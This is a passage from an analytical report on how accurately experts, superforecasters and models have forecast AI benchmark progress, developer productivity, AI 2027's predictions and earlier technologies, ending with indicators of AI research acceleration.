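| Around the start of 2025 | 421 survey respondents | Best score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
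| Around the start of 2025 | 421 survey respondents | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| 2025 | Forecasters for METR's trial | Effect of AI on the time developers need | Economists 39% less, machine learning researchers 38% less | 19% more |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
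| November–December 2025 | LEAP | Best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (difficult programming problems) | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP | Longest time horizon at 80% success that METR measures by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 hours | Open until the end of 2026 |

### Level overall, but not on AI

Across the 38 questions, superforecasters did about as well as experts answering on their own subjects. The tournament's most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

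Neither the experts nor the superforecasters expected the AI results, but the experts were less surprised. They gave the four outcomes an average chance of 24.6%, against the superforecasters' 9.7%. Multiplying each group's four probabilities together makes the full set of results about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. This calculation assumes the four questions were independent, but the unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models probably explains all four results, so the ratio is probably not a strong reason to prefer experts.

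The climate questions are another reason for caution. The experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but this time they were further from the truth. Perhaps experts are more optimistic about their own subjects, which helps their scores when a field moves quickly and hurts them when it doesn't. Two climate questions can't establish this, but it would help explain how the groups could differ so much on AI and still score about the same overall.

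Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules: assume no change, or extend the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have forecast the AI benchmarks very badly, so trend extrapolation is the more serious comparison. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals were, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation, because taking a median doesn't correct errors that nearly everyone makes.

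*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an earlier experiment, run by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated benchmark progress. The actual results fell at the far upper end of the ranges they had thought plausible. However, both exercises included the MATH benchmark, so their findings partly overlap.

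### Short-term accuracy and long-term views

The tournament was partly meant to find out whose long-term forecasts deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their forecasts of long-term risks, and none was statistically significant. The results therefore give little evidence for favoring the forecasts of participants who were worried about AI over those of participants who weren't, or the reverse.

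The 2025 survey in the table gave a similar result on a question closer to research automation. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. The group with later dates forecast the year's results slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance. Someone with a later date might still expect high benchmark scores but think the scores are weak evidence of how well AI does real work.

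The tournament could have missed a weak relationship. Thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill only roughly, and the noise in those scores pushes any correlation towards zero. Most of the questions also had nothing to do with AI, so being good at them may not be the relevant skill. At most, the result means that nobody can currently use the tournament's scores to claim that the better forecasters agree with them.

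The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. In one, participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The answer will be clear, but it will depend on one person's opinion.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025 partly to learn who forecasts well without waiting years for results. Every month or so, it sends a new set of questions to the same group of experts, superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Some questions have deadlines within a year, and others have deadlines as late as 2040. The institute sometimes repeats a question to see whether people have changed their minds. It also collects participants' reasons, and Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of these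 explanations from the first three rounds.

The round of 20 November to 20 December 2025 was about AI research and development. The Forecasting Research Institute designed it around the possibility of an intelligence explosion. One question was about the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, because skill at difficult programming might help AI systems improve AI. The median expert expected that score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

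Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the panel's typical expert had been wrong by about five years. LiveCodeBench Pro changes its problems over time, and later models could score lower on a harder set. But the 2026 question is about the highest score, and the institute says the answer can no longer be below 33%.

The score is weaker evidence of ability than it sounds. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would still solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. With several companies testing several models, one such lucky run is plausible. The forecasters should still have allowed for a fluke, because they were predicting the best score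 by any model on a small set of problems.

The median also doesn't show how much the panel disagreed. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. If that quarter also does well on other questions, the institute can look at their views on research automation, which is a more promising use of the panel than relying on its median.

Other forecasts from the same round show that the typical expert expected a fairly ordinary future. The median forecast for the value of top AI companies per employee at the end of 2030 was $20 million, only about 40% above the level in late 2025. The median forecast for the capacity of the world's largest data centres in 2030 was 92 gigawatts, up from 36 in 2024 and well within the International Energy Agency's projections. It is hard to imagine both figures staying this close to expectations if an intelligence explosion happened in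 the late 2020s, unless it began too late to affect them.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about time horizons in April and May 2026, and the question is still open. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours at the time, and the experts' median forecast for the end of December was 3.4 hours. To reach that, the horizon would have to double about every seven months. If it doubled every four months instead, it would reach about six hours, and the panel would have underestimated progress again.

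### Forecasts of faster work

Forecasters made the opposite mistake when they predicted how much AI would help people in their jobs. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, machine learning researchers predicted 38%, and the developers predicted 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Even after finishing, the developers thought AI had cut their time by 20%.

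The slowdown might have been much smaller or larger than 19%, since METR's confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. But that whole range is far from the forecasts of a speedup. A forecast of 39% less time means working about 1.6 times as fast.

These results are for the AI tools of early 2025. METR (2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

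METR considers the second trial an unreliable guide to how much AI now helps. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had barred AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

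The missing people and tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most, so METR expects the true gain to be larger than its estimates. It thinks AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. The more cautious reading fits the data better. The 2025 expert forecasts may turn out to be fairly accurate for the tools of 2026, but the experts were asked about earlier tools, and no measurement has yet shown that they were right about the later ones.

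### The scenario that ran ahead of events

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, by comparing actual AI progress with the progress the scenario predicted for the same period. A score of 1 means that progress matched the predicted pace, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The quantitative predictions scored about 0.65 overall.

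The total depends on how the authors combine the predictions. Giving every prediction equal weight produces a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The authors prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they consider less informative about the pace of AI progress than the other categories. This choice is reasonable, and it makes their own scenario look worse.

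Some individual grades are hard to interpret. METR's time horizons at 80% success grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the originally published graph, which contained an error. The 1.04 figure is better for judging the model, and the 0.66 figure is better for judging what readers saw.

Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but OpenAI's valuation was behind. It rose from $300 billion to $500 billion by October 2025, rather than by June as predicted. In a later reply to the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the grading team wrote that revenue had since moved further ahead of the predictions.

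The scenario did badly on how much AI speeds up software research at AI companies. It projected a speed-up of 1.9 times by the end of 2026. Much of the shortfall comes from the starting point. According to the AI Futures Project, the estimate for early 2025, published before METR's first trial came out, was too high. The current estimate for late 2025 is about the same as the original estimate for the start of that year. This repeats the forecasting mistake from METR's trial, and here the mistake also affected a model of how soon AI will automate research.

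The authors also judge most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace. They were right that AI agents for personal errands would struggle to become popular while coding agents changed programmers' work. They overestimated the leading company's advantage over its rivals, which was three to nine months in the scenario but seems to have been two months at most among American companies. An outsider might grade some of the vaguer predictions more strictly, since people could disagree about, for example, what counts as "frequently" updating a model.

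If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place during 2027. An adjusted estimate, which allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, is mid-2028 to mid-2030. Both estimates assume, as the scenario does, that the jump will happen, so they can't show whether it will.

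### Benchmarks, productivity and revenue

The tournament and LEAP panels underestimated benchmark scores, but respondents to the 2025 survey were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The record is too mixed to conclude that experts underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how useful it is.

Those respondents were unusual. Most had found the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a website about AI progress, and half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. They also forecast only a year ahead, while the tournament's participants forecast up to three years ahead. Either difference could explain why the survey respondents did better, and no one has had both kinds of forecaster answer the same questions at the same time.

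Epoch AI finds that some forecasters underestimated scores on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, because they expected companies to avoid publishing high scores for fear of attracting scrutiny. These forecasters were partly predicting what companies would disclose, and they misjudged it. Others focused on how hard the tasks were and paid too little attention to the existing trend.

The same forecasters predicted events less accurately than benchmark scores. In 2025, OpenAI raised its official risk level for cyberattacks, for weapons such as biological ones, and for models acting on their own. The survey's median forecasts for these increases were 60%, 30% and 65%, respectively. Their average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are a very small sample, but the weapons forecast was low because forecasters doubted that AI would give novices meaningful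 help.

Revenue is the clearest exception to the idea that experts exaggerate AI's practical effects. Even this enthusiastic group expected only about half of what the three companies were earning by the end of 2025. Part of the error came from using an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of the correct figure of about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also reasoned that revenue would double or triple, when it actually grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

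Overestimates of AI's practical gains are best documented in one narrow area, the time it saves skilled programmers. Benchmarks consist of tidy tasks that can be marked quickly and automatically, whereas the developers in METR's first trial had to meet the standards of large, mature projects. Higher benchmark scores needn't mean much time saved on such projects. Revenue from AI tools can still grow, because customers pay for tools they expect to help them, and the developers in the trial believed that AI had saved them time when it hadn't.

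### Why an intelligence explosion remains unscored

Experts' underestimates of benchmark scores are a reason to expect full automation sooner, but they are much weaker evidence about what would happen next. Suppose an expert gives full automation by some date a 30% chance, and an explosion a 40% chance if full automation happens. After several benchmark surprises, the expert raises the 30% to 50%. The overall chance of an explosion by that route rises from 12% to 20%, but the surprises have not tested the 40% estimate. That estimate depends on matters such as whether experiments run short of computing power, which no benchmark in the table measures.

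METR's trials don't test the 40% either. They measured how long individuals took to complete software tasks while doing most of the thinking themselves. A large speed-up could have coincided with slow AI progress if ideas or computing power were the bottleneck, and a slowdown among programmers in 2025 is compatible with very rapid progress once AI can do the work without their help.

The absence of an intelligence explosion so far is only slight evidence against any forecaster. Suppose one forecaster gives an explosion a 60% chance by 2035 but only a 2% chance by the end of 2026, while a more sceptical one gives it 5% and 0.2%. If 2026 ends without an explosion, an observer undecided between them should raise the odds in favour of the sceptic by less than 2% (a factor of 0.998/0.98). *AI 2027* puts its explosion in 2027, so if that year passes without one, that would be strong evidence against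 the scenario as written, but only slight evidence against a forecaster who expects the same thing in 2032.

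## The record of expert forecasts of other technologies

Experts have forecast other technologies for decades, and many of the dates they gave have now passed. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes one of the most ambitious early attempts, a RAND study of the following fifty years. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of those were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel went through four rounds of the Delphi method, about two months apart.

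### The future as seen from 1964

The science panel first listed 49 breakthroughs that its members thought were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. In the second round, members spread the probability of each breakthrough over a series of periods, and the organisers worked out the year by which each member gave it a 50% chance of happening. In later rounds, the organisers returned the items that members disagreed about, along with the majority's dates and the dissenters' reasons.

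| Forecast | Median date | Middle half of answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, cheap and effective contraception | 1970 | 1970–1983 | Happened |
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 | 1972–1988 | Depends on the meaning of "reliable" |
| Widespread automatic decision-making in industrial and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 | Arguable, since software informs many such decisions but seldom makes them |
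| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | Not yet |
| A machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Not by 2000 |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not yet |
| International agreements that guarantee everyone a basic living from the output of automation | 2024 | 2018–2100 | Not by 2024 |

The automation panel also expected that automating office work and services would displace a quarter of the workforce, probably in the second half of the 1970s. Nearly all of its members considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval, but nothing on the scale the panel predicted happened.

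The IQ question is the closest to today's forecasts about AI. Gordon and Helmer first asked when computers would become "the most significant intelligence on earth", and about a quarter of the answers were "never". They then asked instead about a machine that "comprehends" IQ tests, and the median answer became 1995. Next, they explained that comprehending meant only being able to answer printed questions in English. This clearer wording narrowed the middle half of the answers from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000 and moved the median to 1990, which was decades too early.

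Later assessments of the study have been informal. Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, lists 13 forecasts that were on target and five big misses, including fusion and a crewed landing on Mars. He calls his review cursory, and it is also generous. He counts "more reliable weather forecasts" as a success, though the panel had predicted reliable forecasts, not just more reliable ones. He also counts automated translation, which the science panel expected by the mid-1970s but which became useful only decades after that. Gordon mentions a 1970 review of the forecasts, but most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived.

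*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), RAND's retrospective, points out that the study expected a world population of 8 billion by 2100, but there were already 7.8 billion people in 2020. The population panel had a long series of data and deliberately forecast slower growth than the trend implied. It expected the population to grow by about 2 billion between 1963 and 2000, but it grew by about 3 billion. Growth slowed later than the panel expected.

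Some of the misses are weak evidence of poor technical judgement. Whether people land on Mars, for example, depends on whether a government pays for it. The weapons panel therefore gave separate dates for normal development and for a crash programme. It thought a crash programme would at least halve the wait for more than half of the weapons. When members had to give a single date, they also had to guess whether there would be a crash programme, and their answers varied more.

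Some years after another Delphi study, conducted in 1969, researchers asked its contributors to review their forecasts. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reports that the forecasts proved over-optimistic and that many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

### Why one study finds 14% and another 76%

Researchers have since scored technology forecasts more systematically, with very different results. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

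*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that 38 to 39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those for 11 years or more. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 therefore had to come true between 2007 and 2013, while one made in 2000 for 2030 had from 2021 to 2039. The long-range forecasts did much worse despite having much wider windows.

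Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, had already studied how forecasting methods compare for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that quantitative trends predicted timing better than expert opinion did. Part of that advantage may come from the choice of questions, since forecasters can extrapolate a trend only if someone has been measuring it, and well-measured technologies may be easier to predict.

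Fye and colleagues found that events were as likely to happen before the forecast date as after it. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though the reasons were unclear from the data. Forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation before they could be scored, but succeeded about as often as the rest.

Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. They left out statements too vague to assess, such as "growing role of information", and forecasts with no clear date. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "X may be available if research goes well" became "X will be available". Ten senior Army scientists then scored the statements, with four to ten of them scoring each one.

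A statement got full marks if by 2020 any technologically developed country had tested and qualified a working system, put one on sale, or used one, even experimentally. Partly correct statements got partial credit. The average score was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information, and 0.65 for those with mainly physical effects, such as guns and armour.

The two scoring rules can disagree about the same forecast. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a technology would exist in 2020. The 30% rule allows an error of about seven years either way.

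| The technology arrives in | Fye and colleagues' rule | Kott and Perconti's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Failure, because it came too early | Full marks |
| 2018 | Success | Full marks |
| 2026 | Success | No marks, unless partly ready by 2020 |

The samples also differ, so nobody can convert one hit rate into the other. Neither rate accounts for how obvious the forecasts were. Predicting in the 1990s that drones would carry laser designators was safer than predicting that electromagnetic guns would fly on gunships. Kott and Perconti's list also includes forecasts that contradict each other, such as that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons by 2020 and that an aircraft's laser would be able to destroy other aircraft, so one of the two was bound to get credit. A larger gap, which they acknowledge, is that they didn't count technologies that arrived without anyone having forecast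 them.

In 1981, researchers wrote 18 scenarios for mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had turned out right. Tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably had some skill, but much less than 72% suggests.

A hit rate also leaves out how confident the forecasters were. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they called very likely by 2000. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of them good and timely. Open Philanthropy notes that Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90 to 95% to come true, when about 45% did. If they had given every item a 92.5% chance, their average Brier score would be 0.47, nearly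 twice as bad as answering 50% every time. This reading is harsh, because they actually claimed that a "responsible opinion" could be found in favour of each innovation, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these opinions. Many of the items were also ambiguous.

### Old predictions of human-level AI

Predictions about AI also have a track record, though a messier one. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, more than a third of which put it 15 to 25 years away. They also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and for several years people cited this as evidence that AI researchers had no special insight.

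Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found that the second conclusion resulted from a spreadsheet error. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had used described how a person arrived at a prediction, for example by appealing to an expert's authority. The data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

The cluster at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that column, but it is harder to interpret than it seems. A 1970 prediction of human-level AI by 1990 looks identical in a chart of intervals to a 2010 prediction of it by 2030, though the first was wrong and the second may yet be right. People who expect AI soon are also more likely to publish a date than people who expect it in two centuries. The study is good evidence that confident predictions of AI within a generation are nothing new, but poor evidence about whether experts forecast AI's arrival better than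 other people.

### When energy costs fell faster than anyone expected

Energy is a better test of expert elicitation, because researchers have asked experts for probability ranges and can compare them with measured costs. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checks expert and model forecasts for six technologies against actual costs in 2019. The model forecasts were generated as if from various past years.

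The models used two simple rules. Moore's law, in the general form used here, assumes that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law ties the cost *C* to the total amount *x* that manufacturers have ever produced:

*C* = *a* × *x*^(−*w*)

where *a* sets the starting level and *w* measures how fast costs fall with experience. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*). If *w* is 0.32, a doubling cuts the cost by about 20%.

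If total production grows at a constant rate, the two rules give the same forecast. At 30% growth a year and a *w* of 0.32, the cost falls by about 8% a year and ends the decade at 43% of its starting level. But if production growth speeds up to 60% a year, Wright's law gives a fall of 14% a year, which brings the cost to 22% of its starting level after ten years. Extending the old yearly trend would give a forecast about twice as high.

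Meng and colleagues found that the models' ranges captured the 2019 costs better than the experts' ranges did, and that the models' medians were closer. But for almost all of the technologies, every method underestimated progress, and costs generally ended up lower than predicted. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policy, social pressure and markets were changing the whole energy sector.

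Experts' ranges for 2030 are still generally narrower than the models', which fits a wider pattern. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that retrospective reviews have found many expert forecasts seriously overconfident, with outcomes falling outside the forecast ranges too often.

One reason may be fear of ridicule. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that much. Such a fall requires a decline of only about 15% a year. The professor and the PhD student who told Field about the pressures on academics described a similar risk in forecasting an intelligence explosion.

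Expert forecasts of the cost of wind power in 2050 fell by about half in five years. Ryan Wiser and colleagues surveyed wind specialists in 2015 and again in 2020. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports the second survey, in which the specialists expected costs to fall by 37 to 49% by 2050. The forecast dropped partly because costs had fallen unexpectedly far between the surveys. If five years of data can halve a forecast for 2050, the experts in 2015 should have been very uncertain. The new forecast may also be too cautious, since it implies a fall of only about 2% a year.

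The results for the six energy technologies are also not independent of each other. Meng and colleagues caution in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that they studied one period and a set of related technologies. If the errors in six results have a correlation of 0.5, then by the formula for correlated experts they provide about as much information as 1.7 independent results.

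### Where the comparison with AI research breaks down

Researchers can test a cost model hundreds of times by using only the data available in, say, 1995 or 2005 to forecast later years that have already happened. They can test forecasts of AI benchmark scores and time horizons the same way, because these have also been measured over time. They can't test forecasts of the step from full automation to acceleration, because that step has never happened.

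Automated research could also change the process that produced the past data, because the research workforce would start to grow as fast as the AI improves. A forecast in the style of Moore's law would miss this completely, just as it misses a jump in production growth. A forecast in the style of Wright's law, based on research effort, would account for it, but experts would still have to supply the disputed values that models of an intelligence explosion depend on. So although models forecast energy costs more accurately than experts did, that gives little reason to prefer a model here.

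Costs could equally fall more slowly than the trend implies. Gambhir (2021) lists reasons why falling costs might level off, including shortages of materials and physical limits to efficiency. Solar prices rose slightly in early 2021, when polysilicon became scarce. Shortages of chips or electricity could similarly slow AI research.

For the same reason, computing's good forecasting record is less reassuring than it looks. Kott and Perconti report that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. The suggested explanation is that computing's capability was already rising and its cost falling steadily in 1967, and both trends continued. The 1964 panel's forecast of a machine with a high IQ was also about computers, but there was no trend in machine intelligence to extend, and the forecast failed.

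None of these error rates can be applied to forecasts of AI research automation. Multiplying an expert's forecast by 14% or 76% would be meaningless, since each figure depends on a scoring rule and a mixture of mostly unrelated technologies. The direction of the errors can't be applied either, because it differs between the records. The 1964 panels were too early on fusion and Mars, the energy experts expected too little progress, and Fye and colleagues found early and late errors equally common. Only the first of these records would support moving every AI forecast ten years later on the grounds that experts are too optimistic.

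Some lessons about method do apply, such as using wider ranges than feel natural. In Gordon and Helmer's study, when the median date for an event was *x* years away, the middle half of the panel's answers ran on average from about 2*x*/3 to 5*x*/3 years away. The date by which members were 90% sure was typically about 1.8 times as far away as their 50% date. An expert who in 2026 gives full automation a 50% chance by 2036 would, on the same pattern, be 90% sure of it by 2044. For fusion, that pattern would have meant 90% confidence by about 2004.

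Base rates are a useful starting point if the forecaster says which record they come from and how that record was scored. For a quantity with a good series of measurements, the trend is usually a better starting point, and an expert who departs from it should explain why. The population panel had reasons for departing from the trend, but it expected them to matter sooner than they did.

The exact wording of a forecast matters most when someone checks whether it came true. Kott and Perconti asked whether a working system existed, not whether armies had bought it, because purchases depend on politics and wars. Organisers of AI workshops can likewise ask separately when AI could do all of a company's research and when a company will let it. Otherwise, an expert who is right about the technology could score worse than one who correctly guessed that a company's lawyers would block its use.

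## Testing a workshop's conclusions against later measurements

The participants in CSET's July 2025 workshop published no probabilities, so nobody can score them for accuracy. But they listed indicators to measure, and readers can compare the workshop's takeaways with later measurements. An indicator helps test the takeaways if people with rival views would expect it to move differently. Toner and colleagues sort their fourteen indicators into three groups.

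| Group | Indicator | Especially valuable | Especially easy to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad capabilities | Completing tasks that take people a long time | Yes | Yes |
| | Completing "messy" tasks | Yes | |
| | Learning new facts, skills and ideas on the fly | Yes | |
| Benchmarks for AI research | Software and hardware engineering | | Yes |
| | Conducting experiments | | Yes |
| | Having ideas | | |
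| | Strategy and leadership | | |
| Signs inside companies | How companies divide their research spending | | |
| | Whom they hire and lay off | | |
| | Size and sophistication of the tasks they give to AI | Yes | |
| | What kinds of task the research involves | | |
| | Gap between internal and public models | | Yes |
| | Pace of research progress | Yes | Yes |
| | Researchers' impressions | Yes | Yes |

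The first two groups may give early warning, because AI can usually do a task before companies rely on it for that task. Signs inside companies reflect real work but may lag. Hiring could lag the most, since a company might stop relying on its researchers before it stops recruiting them.

Even the leading indicators might give little notice of full automation. Full automation would require AI to set research strategy, and Toner and colleagues warn that there may be little data on its progress at this until shortly beforehand. They suggest timing how long AI takes to progress from engineering to experiments, and from experiments to ideas. Forecasters would then have only two intervals from which to predict the third, from ideas to strategy.

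### What AI systems can do

METR's time horizons, the obvious indicator to follow in 2025, are becoming less useful. A test can't separate AI systems that complete nearly all of its longest tasks, and adding longer tasks means finding out how long skilled people take to do them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

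Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that time horizons are almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, because a computer marks every task, the AI never has to work with anyone else, and its mistakes rarely have consequences. He also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. METR largely accepts the first objection, that the tasks are artificial. That objection is a good reason not to assume that a model with a long time horizon can run a research project. It is a weaker reason to doubt the trend, because the tasks were about equally artificial for old and new models.

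METR has some direct evidence on messier work. In March 2026 it reported that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' repairs that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests, according to its *研究笔记*, the Chinese version of its list of research notes.

METR has also compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains the measure, called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people and an AI system achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI system achieves more for the same money. METR estimated, very roughly, that people spend $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, so $10,000 would buy about 4%. It let six models spend up to $10,000 per run, and the best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's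 maintainer thought about 70% of the AI-generated ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original.

This fits the finding by Kirgis and colleagues that agents working on unpublished research questions did the engineering well but the research badly. However, IFP cites a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time managed 23%. That project had a numerical measure of success, whereas the agents in the Kirgis study had to judge for themselves what would make a good paper. AI may be far ahead of people on research with a numerical measure of success and far behind on research that requires this kind of judgment.

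### How much AI helps researchers

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents alone have therefore more than doubled a typical Anthropic researcher's output. A simple model, which is not necessarily his, shows how eight can shrink to two. Suppose that

output = code^*s* × other work^(1 − *s*)

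where *s* is the importance of code. If other work stays the same and *s* is one third, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the output. If *s* is 0.1, output rises by only 23%. Kwa assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is questionable for code written by AI, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him. Doubling what researchers produce also wouldn't double the pace of progress if they were waiting for computing power.

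Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Benjamin Todd extrapolates from the company's data that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement). Such forecasts depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Extending the two figures in a straight line gives 51% in February 2027, while multiplying the odds by the same factor again gives at least 92%.

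OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", but people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. Both companies' figures measure how much work AI does, which could rise a lot without speeding up progress.

Researchers' impressions are even harder to interpret. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). That was twice the figure from a few months earlier. METR (2026) had already criticised one of Anthropic's staff surveys for problems including its sample size and framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

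Staff may also be answering a question about speed when the organisers care about value. If AI makes it easy to produce charts that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, people finish many more tasks without achieving much more. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in its own survey. By Amdahl's law, even a true twelvefold gain would make research only about twice as fast if it applied to 55% of the work.

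In a pilot experiment for METR, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud measured people's progress instead of relying on impressions. They randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

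The pilot didn't require anyone to work without AI, a requirement that had discouraged developers from taking part in METR's second trial. As a result, it can show only how much more the newer model helps than the older one, not how much AI helps in total. The task also has a clear score, so the gain may be smaller on vaguer work.

### Whether progress has become faster

Evidence on the pace of AI progress conflicted in August 2026. IFP noted that Anthropic's own tests showed capabilities on a new, steeper trend since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up. Anthropic has set a threshold for itself at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in its August risk report that it didn't believe it had reached that threshold.

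Anthropic let four METR researchers spend 11 weeks at the company assessing how much its AI R&D had sped up. They looked at internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

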